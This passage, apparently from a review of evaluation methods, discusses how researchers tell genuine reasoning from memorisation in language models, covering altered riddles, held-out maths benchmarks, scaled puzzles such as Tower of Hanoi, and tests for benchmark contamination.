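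Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that it makes statistical sense to expect a trick because almost every riddle has one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the question at hand needs one. This describes the behaviour fairly but doesn't establish whether the models could have checked. A tester could find out by stating in the prompt that the wording is exactly as intended. If accuracy on the altered riddles rose sharply, the models would have been guessing at the sender's intention, not failing to understand the question.

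Unfamiliar rules may be harder for people too. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse in base 9 under time pressure. They expect people to succeed with enough time, but did not test any. The critics of the letter-string results did test people, and found that they coped well with the shuffled alphabets.

The Riddle Riddle has the clearest human comparison. People found the altered riddles easier than the originals, which suggests that the altered riddles are not generally confusing. This doesn't show that people are better at resisting a memorised answer, because most participants probably hadn't memorised one, and the researchers excluded the few replies from people who already knew a riddle. A fairer test would be to teach people the original riddles and give them the altered ones a few days later.

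Altered questions can also have more than one good answer. The researchers had planned to accept only one answer per riddle, but after seeing the replies they also accepted others that made sense. For the altered cowboy riddle, they accepted the reply that the horse is called Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday. A model could therefore repeat the old trick and still get full marks. All nine models also did worse on the altered riddles under the original marking plan, so the change in marking did not create the overall result.

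Some items remain doubtful. In one riddle, the largest of a circle, a square and a triangle is the triangle, because the word has the most letters. The altered version has a tiny triangle, a medium circle and a large rectangle. "Rectangle" is both the largest shape and the longest word, so a solver who looks for the trick still gets the right answer. In another altered riddle, about when Christmas ends, the only accepted answer is 25 December, although someone who counts the twelve days of Christmas would choose a date in January.

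Testers can catch such items before an experiment by writing down the answer each strategy would give and dropping any question where the answers coincide. Besides marking the answers, they can classify the explanations, as Fascendini and colleagues did. By that measure, models looked for a trick in 49.7% of their replies to altered riddles, compared with 11.6% for people.

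## Tests on problems the model cannot have seen

Every altered problem starts from an original that may be in the model's training data. A held-out task avoids this because it was written after the training cutoff, kept private, or never solved before. If the task really stayed out of the training data, a model that solves it can't have copied the answer.

Researchers hold tasks out in four main ways, and each can leak.

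| Method | How it can leak |
|---|---|
| Write new problems to match an old benchmark | Developers may have trained on similar problems, and testing through an API sends the questions to the provider |
| Use problems dated after the training cutoff | The stated cutoff may be wrong, later training may add newer text, or a "new" problem may repeat an old one |
| Keep the problems private | API traffic, contractors, or a funder or developer with access to the problems |
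| Use problems nobody has solved | An overlooked solution in the literature, or hints from the person working with the model |

None of these methods stops a model from using a memorised solution method, such as the snail formula.

### A new version of GSM8K

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems built as an equivalent of the school maths benchmark GSM8K. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one of similar difficulty, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem where their answer differed from it. After this step and a quality audit, 1,375 of the original 2,108 problems remained. The team then dropped some more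 so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, since larger numbers are harder for models.

The comparison only works if the two sets are equally difficult, and the team checked this in several ways. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets.

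The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. The two sets contain different problems, so the results can't be paired. With about 1,200 problems in each set and accuracy around 80%, a difference of up to 3 points could easily be due to chance. A consistent drop across a family of models is therefore better evidence than a drop in one model.

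Even the affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, so recalled answers explain only part of its GSM8K score.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, which requires log-probabilities and so grey-box access. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its training included synthetic data about solution steps, which may have passed on information about GSM8K without including its questions. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark by collecting similar problems or by choosing the version that scores best on it.

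To test commercial models, the team had to send GSM1k through the companies' APIs. They held back a few finished problems in case the rest leaked. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, so GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest.

### Comparing results before and after a cutoff

If problems have publication dates, a tester can check whether a model's accuracy is lower on those published after its training cutoff. The later problems may be harder, so the tester also needs a comparison that prior exposure to the problems can't affect, such as an older model whose cutoff predates all of them.

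Suppose a new model scores 85% on problems from before its cutoff and 65% on later ones, while the older model scores 50% and 45%. The older model has seen neither set, so its 5-point drop is an estimate of the difference in difficulty. The rest of the new model's drop may come from exposure:

$$(85 - 65) - (50 - 45) = 15 \text{ points}$$

This calculation assumes that harder problems cost both models the same number of points, which is doubtful when one model is much stronger.

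*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 problems from two American school competitions, AIME and HMMT, and used human results to account for differences in difficulty. People at the same rank in each year's field should be about equally good, so the change in their scores shows how much the difficulty changed.

Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than their 2025 results would predict. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, which is less well known and so less likely to be in training data. This difference supports the view that contamination raised the AIME 2024 scores, because a general weakness on the 2025 problems should have affected both competitions. But each AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a 10-point gap for a single model amounts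 to three problems.

### Competitions as a supply of new problems

MathArena is a public leaderboard that tests models on new competitions, usually within hours or days. By the time of the 2025 paper, it had covered 162 problems and more than 50 models. Each model answers every problem four times, and the leaderboard flags any model released after the competition.

A model released before a competition can't have trained on its problems. OpenAI's o3-mini came out at the end of January 2025, days before that year's AIME. At high reasoning effort it scored 86.7% on AIME and 67.5% on HMMT, about level with the top 1% of human participants (84.4% and 66.8%). A model can therefore get excellent results in competition maths without having seen the problems.

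GPT-5 had the highest average in the paper, 91.3% across four competitions, but OpenAI released it after all four had taken place. It did much worse on proofs, which human experts graded. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad it earned 16 of 42 points, 3 short of a bronze medal, even though it could choose the best of 32 attempts at each proof. These scores are from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

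Being new doesn't guarantee that a problem is original. Using OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of 8 AIME 2025 problems and 1 HMMT 2025 problem online. The first AIME problem asks for the sum of all bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base *b*, 17 means *b* + 7 and 97 means 9*b* + 7. Someone had already asked on the website Quora when one of these expressions divides the other. The solution is short:

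$$9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) - 56$$

*b* + 7 must divide 56. Since *b* is greater than 9, *b* + 7 is either 28 or 56, so *b* is 21 or 49, and the answer is their sum, 70. A model that had seen the Quora page would still have had to recognise the reworded question.

The eight problems make up more than a quarter of the competition. Most were easy, and Balunovic and colleagues concluded that they did not affect the overall results. That is plausible for strong models, which would probably solve them anyway. For a weaker model, a tester could score only the other 22.

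MathArena's margins of error are probably too narrow, because MathArena treats the four answers to each problem as independent. On that assumption, a score of 90% on 30 problems has a margin of about 5 points either way, but the margin would be about 11 points if a model always got the same result on all four attempts at a problem.

Competition problems also don't stay held out for long. The training data of Claude Fable 5.1 runs to June 2026, so an AIME from 2025 or early 2026 is no longer a clean test for it. Testers need new problems for each generation of models, which makes generations harder to compare.

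### Private exams at a Spanish university

Sánchez Salido and colleagues' "none of the others" experiment used the public MMLU benchmark and a private entrance exam from UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university. On the original questions in English, the 16 models averaged 66% on MMLU and 69% on the private exam, so public exposure wasn't necessary for a good score. But exposure could still have raised the MMLU scores, because the two exams weren't matched for difficulty and MMLU includes professional and graduate-level questions.

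Translations of both exams are less likely than the originals to match text a model has memorised. If memorised wording mattered, replacing the correct option should have lowered accuracy more in the original language. For MMLU, the drop was slightly larger in translation, at 58% against 57%, and for the private exam it was almost identical in both languages. In a 2026 summary of the work, the team calls the differences between languages minimal.

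In *To What Extent Is LLM Performance on Multiple-Choice Questions Driven by Data Leakage?*, Sánchez Salido, Ghajari and colleagues (2026) used 11,881 questions from UNED's final-year exams. The university had never published the answer keys, but students might have shared them, so the team searched the web for every question. Of the 8,324 questions with a clear search result, 5,135 had no match and 3,189 had a possible match. Most of the possible matches came from one website that had the questions without the answers.

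The team checked 287 of the other 378 matches by hand and found answer keys for 18, on student forums and similar sites. They didn't count these as usable leaks, partly because the answers were often in formats that are hard to extract. They estimated that at least 99.97% of the questions had not been meaningfully exposed. Counting the 18 as leaks would imply about 24 leaked questions among the 8,324, or 0.3%, still too few to affect the scores much. The search could not detect reworded questions, pages behind a login or screenshots in private groups.

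Five models, including DeepSeek-R1, generally scored about 70% or higher in each broad subject area. The team concludes that leaked questions are not the main reason for models' success on multiple-choice exams.

The models did best in courses on English language and culture and worst in courses specific to Spain, such as Spanish law and the structure of the Spanish economy. This looks like a difference in knowledge. A model may answer a question it has never seen by recalling a fact it has memorised, so correct answers don't show that the models reasoned their way to them.

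### Whether secrecy keeps a benchmark useful

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together that it can no longer tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. They measured it with an index that runs from 0 to 1:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}$$

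Here $s_1$ is the best model's score, $s_5$ is the fifth-best model's score, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is close to 1 when this difference is small compared with SE.

The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and it advises designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks saturated at half the study's overall rate of 48%, a sample of four would still contain at least two saturated ones about a quarter of the time, and would then look much like the public group. The study therefore gives little support to the claim that private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones.

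The overall figure of 29 also depends on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. They used the square root of the number of questions, instead of the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. For a benchmark with 1,000 questions where the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%, their method gives an index of 0.79 (high saturation), while using all 1,000 questions gives 0.0005 (very low). When they used the full number of questions across the study, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking from most to least saturated changed little.

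Saturation is also different from contamination, since the top models may score similarly because they have all mastered the task. A private benchmark can saturate quickly and still have reliably measured how well models handle unseen problems.

### FrontierMath and the developer with access

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems from the research group Epoch AI, is mostly private. In December 2024, as OpenAI announced a record score on it, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and Epoch AI set some problems aside as a check.

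Critics objected that outsiders had no way to verify the agreement. A developer could also benefit without training on the problems, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model. Balunovic and colleagues argue that selective access gives some developers an unfair advantage, and that outsiders can't properly check results on a secret set.

Later results make privileged access a poor explanation for high scores in general. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports tests that Epoch AI ran itself, with the same harness for every model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on tier 4, the hardest level, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. Epoch AI's arrangement was with OpenAI, so it can't explain why an Anthropic model was ahead. Progress was also very fast, as Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on the same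 tier in early 2026.

By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on tier 4 of FrontierMath. At that level the benchmark can hardly distinguish between the best models, although most of its problems were never public.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Most benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to grade. Epoch AI has also tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and graphic design, and judged the models by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65% in the first round. That is far below Astra's 98% on the hardest maths problems.

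A second round covered six models, including newer versions of both. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

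These tasks have no public answer key, and a model can't complete them by recalling a single fact. They are not fully held out, though, since Epoch AI publishes much of its work and models may have trained on earlier examples. The test is better for finding out whether a model can do the job than why it fails, because a low score can reflect poor visual design or difficulty with a software tool as well as weak reasoning.

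### The Riemann hypothesis

A famous unsolved problem offers the strongest protection against recall, because there is no answer to memorise. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers *s* with a real part greater than 1, the function is the infinite sum

$$\zeta(s) = \frac{1}{1^s} + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and according to the hypothesis, every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. This would tightly limit how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a smooth estimate.

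On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. According to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians announced the next day that several Lean checkers had confirmed the proof.

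Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. As Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, people still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they care about. That is far easier than reading the proof, because the statement of the hypothesis is only a few lines long.

The result rules out two of the four ways of reaching a correct answer. Claude can't have recalled the proof or adapted a near-duplicate, because nobody had proved the hypothesis in 167 years of trying. It could still have reduced the problem to known methods or combined many of them.

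An earlier attempt supports this. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised a lower bound in a closely related question about the function's zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%, as Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports. Anthropic described the result as extending the reach of mathematicians' existing ideas and didn't expect the same techniques to prove the full hypothesis, so the August work doesn't reveal how the November proof works.

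### How much of the proof was Claude's own work

Alpöge is an expert in number theory, and his guidance may have been essential. He has described directing the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 post about the proof), which suggests that both contributed a lot. To measure the human share, a tester could give the model only the problem statement on some runs, add expert hints on others, and compare the success rates.

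The proof's originality is also hard to judge. Alpöge did not publish a conventional paper. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, his attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". A shorter version, which should be easier to study, followed on 25 November. It has 76,000 lines of code and has also passed computer checks. Mathematicians can trace which known results the code uses, but even if every part is familiar, that won't settle whether Claude reasoned, since human mathematicians also build proofs largely from known results.

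Anyone with the code and enough computing power can repeat the check by running Lean, but outsiders cannot repeat the test. To reproduce the discovery, they would need the same model, a similar budget and a record of Alpöge's guidance. They would also need a model that had never seen the solution, which future models will probably be trained on.

A single proof doesn't show how often a model succeeds. Companies have more reason to announce a solved problem than to list the ones their models failed to solve. If testers chose a list of open problems in advance, they could count the failures too. Epoch AI has started such a list, called FrontierMath: Open Problems.

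## Puzzles made harder step by step

A program can generate as many new puzzles as a tester needs and make them larger while keeping the rules the same. The tester then looks for the size at which accuracy falls. A model that has only memorised solutions should fail at sizes that rarely appear in its training data, whereas one that has learned a general procedure should be able to solve larger puzzles too. Even a model with a general procedure may fail when the puzzles get large enough, because a longer solution gives it more chances to make a mistake and may exceed its maximum output length.

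### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which used four puzzles.

| Puzzle | Task | Length of solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *N* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 moves |
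| Checker Jumping | Swap *N* red and *N* blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forwards | (*N* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take *N* actors and their *N* agents over a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Roughly proportional to *N* |
| Blocks World | Rearrange *N* blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to *N* |

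The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without extended reasoning. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure.

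On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect with five disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight.

The reasoning models also wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, until near the size where accuracy collapsed. They then began to write less, although most were well below their token limits. Shojaee and colleagues see this as a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales.

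In another test, the prompt included an algorithm for solving Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. The models' accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as before, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out the steps even when they did not have to devise them. Tower of Hanoi provides clearer evidence of this, because the Checker Jumping algorithm tries possible moves and backtracks when they fail, so the model still had to search for the solution.

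### Objections and replies

The most widely shared response was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment by Lawsen (2025) dated 10 June 2025. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The Decoder reports that he later called the comment a joke filled with errors, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying he had intended "obvious satire". Some of its arguments are still sound, so each needs checking separately.

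The comment attributes the Tower of Hanoi results to output limits. Its original version assumed that a model had to write out the full list of moves at every step, which would use up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. Readers pointed out that the models wrote only one final list, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. At about 10 tokens per move, eight disks need only 2,550 tokens and 12 need 40,950. The list first exceeds the limit at 13 disks, which need 81,910.

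Lawsen now argues that models cut their answers short before reaching the limit, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain incomplete lists, and perhaps the fall in reasoning effort, but not illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply in their revised paper that the first wrong move came at around move 40 with eight disks, and usually within the first 100 moves with ten disks. They also dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks.

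In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether output length explains the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, continuing each time from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size, it still failed consistently from about eight disks. They conclude that the difficulty lies in the structure of the puzzle. Their result is good evidence against output length as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out slips, since a mistake at any stage ruins the whole run.

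Lawsen was right that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The original experiment included such cases and counted them as failures. Shojaee and colleagues have removed them, but add that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did not share that weakness. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that it had little difficulty with two-person boats, for which the puzzle is solvable only with up to three pairs, and that it also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The larger puzzle is easier than it sounds because one actor and agent can stay in the boat and take the other pairs across one at a time, a repeating pattern of 2 × 100 − 3 = 197 crossings. Gemini struggled most with five pairs and a three-person boat, a puzzle with very few solutions.

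Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" but gives no figures, and says he ran too few trials for a strong statistical test. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for such well-known puzzles are probably in the training data, so a correct program is weak evidence of reasoning. Such a program shows that a model can produce the procedure, perhaps by recall, but not that it can carry out the 32,767 moves itself.

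### How small errors produce a collapse

Suppose that a model knows the right procedure and makes each move correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. If it never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing *t* moves is $p^t$. For Tower of Hanoi, this gives

$$P(\text{success}) = p^{\,2^N - 1}$$

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
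| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 4% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so it roughly squares the chance of success. At 99.99% accuracy per move, the chance of success falls from 90% with ten disks to 81%, 66%, 44%, 19% and then 4% with fifteen. The model follows the same procedure equally well at every size, but on a graph of accuracy against number of disks, its ability seems to collapse beyond a certain size.

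The Apple results are roughly compatible with this. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which implies about 99.3% accuracy per move. The same accuracy predicts a 3% success rate with nine disks, or fewer than one expected success in 25 attempts, and R1's performance collapsed at nine. However, two sizes are a weak test, and slips alone would not make a model write less reasoning on larger puzzles.

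Shojaee and colleagues argue that random sampling was not the main cause of the collapse, because it still occurred at eight disks when R1 ran at temperature 0. At that setting, the model always picks the token it scores highest instead of drawing one at random, but that token can still be wrong.

### Evidence on execution errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution without planning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then a list of those words whose numbers the model had to add up. The longest list a model could handle in one reply with at least 80% accuracy was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models can therefore differ greatly in how long they can follow a plan, even when they are all given the same simple one.

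The constant error rate is a simplification, though. When Sinha and colleagues gave the words one at a time, models without extended reasoning became less accurate as the run went on. Inserting wrong answers into the conversation made further mistakes more likely. The reasoning models they tested did not have this problem.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant error rate fitted their data poorly. They propose that small errors build up inside the model until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy *a* on a task of length *c* has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate *r*, and the number *q* of directions in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. If *q* is 2, it reduces to

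$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

With an invented noise rate of 0.00005, accuracy is 99.97% at length 50, 86% at 100, 39% at 200 and 12% at 400.

A test of the idea on Tower of Hanoi used ten disks labelled in random order, so that a memorised list of moves would be useless, and the prompt included instructions for calculating which disk to move at each step. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all became much less accurate as the number of moves grew, and the formula fitted these declines well. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many falling curves, so the fit does not establish why accuracy fell. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the prompt made the model use one fixed method.

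If isolated slips cause the collapse, catching them should prevent it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They made separate calls to a model for each move and accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of any other. They also threw out replies with warning signs such as bad formatting. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

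$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

For *p* = 99%, a lead of three votes gives about one error per million moves and a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. Much of the success came from the harness, since people had divided the task into single moves. The result still shows that the model could make individual moves reliably enough for voting to correct the remaining errors.

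Voting works less well when a model keeps making the same mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) put the best strategy for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt and asked for one move per call. On Tower of Hanoi, errors were rare and evenly spread. On Checker Jumping, most moves were almost always right, but on larger boards o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time, and extra votes on those moves only confirm the wrong answer. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini solved no puzzles when it saw only one move at a time and 76% when it could also look several moves ahead.

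This limits how far random slips can explain the failures. A model that repeatedly fails in one position does not reliably apply the procedure there, even if it handles nearly every other position. The difficult moves also varied between models, so they were not simply the hardest moves in the puzzle.

### Size and difficulty

The number of pieces in a puzzle can be a poor measure of its difficulty, as River Crossing shows. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of 15 types of puzzle in English and Korean, the obvious measure of size did not consistently grow with difficulty in seven types, and in two of those the harder puzzles were shorter. *PetriBench* (2026) uses Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. As the nets grew, accuracy fell faster on some questions than on others. Models soon had trouble deciding whether the number of tokens had an upper limit,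 but they could still answer a question about the minimum number of steps on much deeper structures.

*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) varies board size and depth of deduction in six kinds of grid puzzle, making them harder in steps. GPT-5 mini, the best of nine models, solved 71% of the easy puzzles, 44% of the medium ones and 24% of the hard ones. On hard puzzles about connecting islands with bridges, accuracy rose by 10% when a tool listed the remaining constraints. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was extracting the constraints from a grid written as text, not reasoning about them. Falling accuracy on such puzzles may therefore partly reflect how well a model reads the board.

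Models can still do worse on larger puzzles when they are allowed to write and run code. *Codoku* (2026) gives coding agents generated programs with missing parts to fill in. Five frontier models solved 39% to 77% of the small puzzles and at most 54% of the large ones, and each model did worse on the large ones. Unlike Tower of Hanoi, these puzzles have no well-known short program that solves every case.

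On other tasks, some models do not collapse at the sizes tested. In *LUCA* (2026), models run experiments on an artificial organism and predict how its gene network behaves. As the network grew from 20 genes to 1,280, a Claude Sonnet model stayed accurate, scoring 98% at the largest size. A DeepSeek model stayed close to it up to 640 genes but then fell from 92% to 82%, and another model did no better than chance from 40 genes upwards. The study left out Claude Opus because, at 640 genes and above, its reasoning used up the output budget before it ran an experiment. Output limits can therefore affect results, even though they don't explain the collapse at eight disks.

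### Mazes with an unfamiliar switch

A November 2026 study, *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, separates task length from the mechanisms a model has to understand. Each of its 50 mazes is an image of a grid. The model is given the goal and the six possible actions, but must work out what the objects do. To open a door, it must pick up the matching key and use the "toggle" action next to the door. To open a gate, it must stand on a switch and toggle the switch.

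GPT-6 Astra solved 11 mazes and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7, all among the 15 mazes without a switch. Neither model solved any of the 35 mazes with a switch. Length was no longer the main obstacle, as both models solved mazes that needed at least 77 actions. Path length explained less than 2% of the variation in their progress, compared with 21% for the older Claude Opus 4.8.

The researchers measured progress as the share of necessary actions a model had completed by the end. After statistical adjustment for path length, a switch and gate lowered this share by 57 percentage points for Astra and 38 for Opus 5.5. Matched pairs of mazes would have given stronger evidence.

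The models' mistakes seem to come from applying the rules of familiar games. Astra tried 63 times to pick up the switch, and it aimed its failed toggles at the gate, as if the gate were a door. Opus 5.5 made similar mistakes and also tried 570 times to pick up a key while standing on the square next to it. That works in MiniGrid, a well-known set of grid games, but not in these mazes.

The study does not show that these models generally can't discover new rules. Astra has done so in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where its score depended heavily on what the harness let it remember. The maze harness showed only the current image, the three before it, and a text summary of earlier events. It gave no written description of the current state. In a trial, three older models solved 27 of 45 attempts with that description and 5 without it. The finding also rests on a single unfamiliar mechanism, and nobody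 tested people on the mazes. Explaining the switch in the prompt and rerunning the same 35 mazes would show whether Astra and Opus 5.5 fail to discover the rule or fail to use it.

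## Tests for whether a model has seen the benchmark

Most published scores come from fixed public benchmarks rather than newly generated puzzles. To interpret such a score, a tester needs to know whether the questions were in the model's training data. The developer can search that data, but outsiders have to infer this from the model's behaviour, and which tests they can run depends on what the API returns.

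| Test | What the tester compares | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Order test | The probability of the benchmark in its published order and in shuffled orders | Log-probabilities for text the tester supplies |
| Completion | The model's ending for a problem and the real ending | Text only |
| Output similarity | Many answers to the same question | Text only |
| "Tells" | The model's next token with and without related text in front | Text, plus prefill (the user writes the start of the model's reply) |
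| Adaptive questioning | The model's replies and a known solution | Text only, though prefill helps |

### Comparing the published order with shuffled ones

The questions in a benchmark file are usually in an arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file should therefore not assign a higher probability to the published order than to any other, but a model trained on the file several times may have learned which question follows which. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) presents a test based on this difference. Despite the paper's title, the test needs grey-box access because it uses the log-probability of every token in the file, which many APIs don't provide.

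In the simplest version, the tester adds up the log-probabilities for the whole file in its published order and then for *m* random shuffles. If *b* of the shuffles turn out more probable than the published order, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{m + 1}$$

If the model has not seen the file, *p* will be 5% or lower at most 5% of the time. No other test in the table guarantees such a limit on false positives. But with 99 shuffles *p* cannot fall below 1%, and each shuffle requires running the model over the whole file again.

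Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into 50 blocks and shuffle the questions only within each block. For block *i* they calculate

$$s_i = \log P(\text{published order}) - \text{average } \log P(\text{shuffled orders})$$

and test whether the average of these differences is above zero. Suppose the average is 8 and the standard deviation across the 50 blocks is 20. The standard error is 20/√50, or about 2.8, so the average lies 2.8 standard errors above zero. Without contamination, that would happen about 0.3% of the time.

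To validate the test, the team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least 10 times in the training data, with p-values below one in ten billion, and missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable when a set appeared about four times.

The team found little evidence of contamination in four open models. The lowest p-value on a single benchmark was 0.1%, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. But the team ran 28 such tests, and at least one of 28 would come out that low by chance about 3% of the time. Mistral-7B's p-value on GSM8K was 51%, which is no sign of contamination, yet the Mistral family did worse on GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match GSM8K. These results can both be right because the order test detects only exact copies in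 the original order, so it misses shuffled copies, reworded questions and practice on similar problems.

The guarantee also fails if the order means something. When a file is numbered or sorted by topic, a model may prefer the published order without having seen it. To check for this, the team ran the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical text, so any flag had to be false. They left out 14 of the 57 subject files in the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU because the test flagged them for BioMedLM or for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU.

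### Finishing a half-quoted problem

Completion tests need only the model's text output. In guided completion, which Golchin and Surdeanu proposed in 2023, the tester names the benchmark, gives the first part of an item and asks for the rest. The tester then repeats the request without naming the benchmark. If the model's ending is closer to the real one when the benchmark is named, the model has probably seen the item as part of that benchmark.

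Partial-prompt completion leaves out the instructions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used it on several sets of maths problems:

1. Cut each problem off after 40%, 60% or 80% of its length.
2. Give the model the first part as plain text, at temperature 0, and let it continue.
3. Compare the continuation with the real ending.

A model's completion is an exact match if it reproduces the ending of the benchmark item word for word. ROUGE-L, a looser measure, scores how much of the original wording appears in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1.

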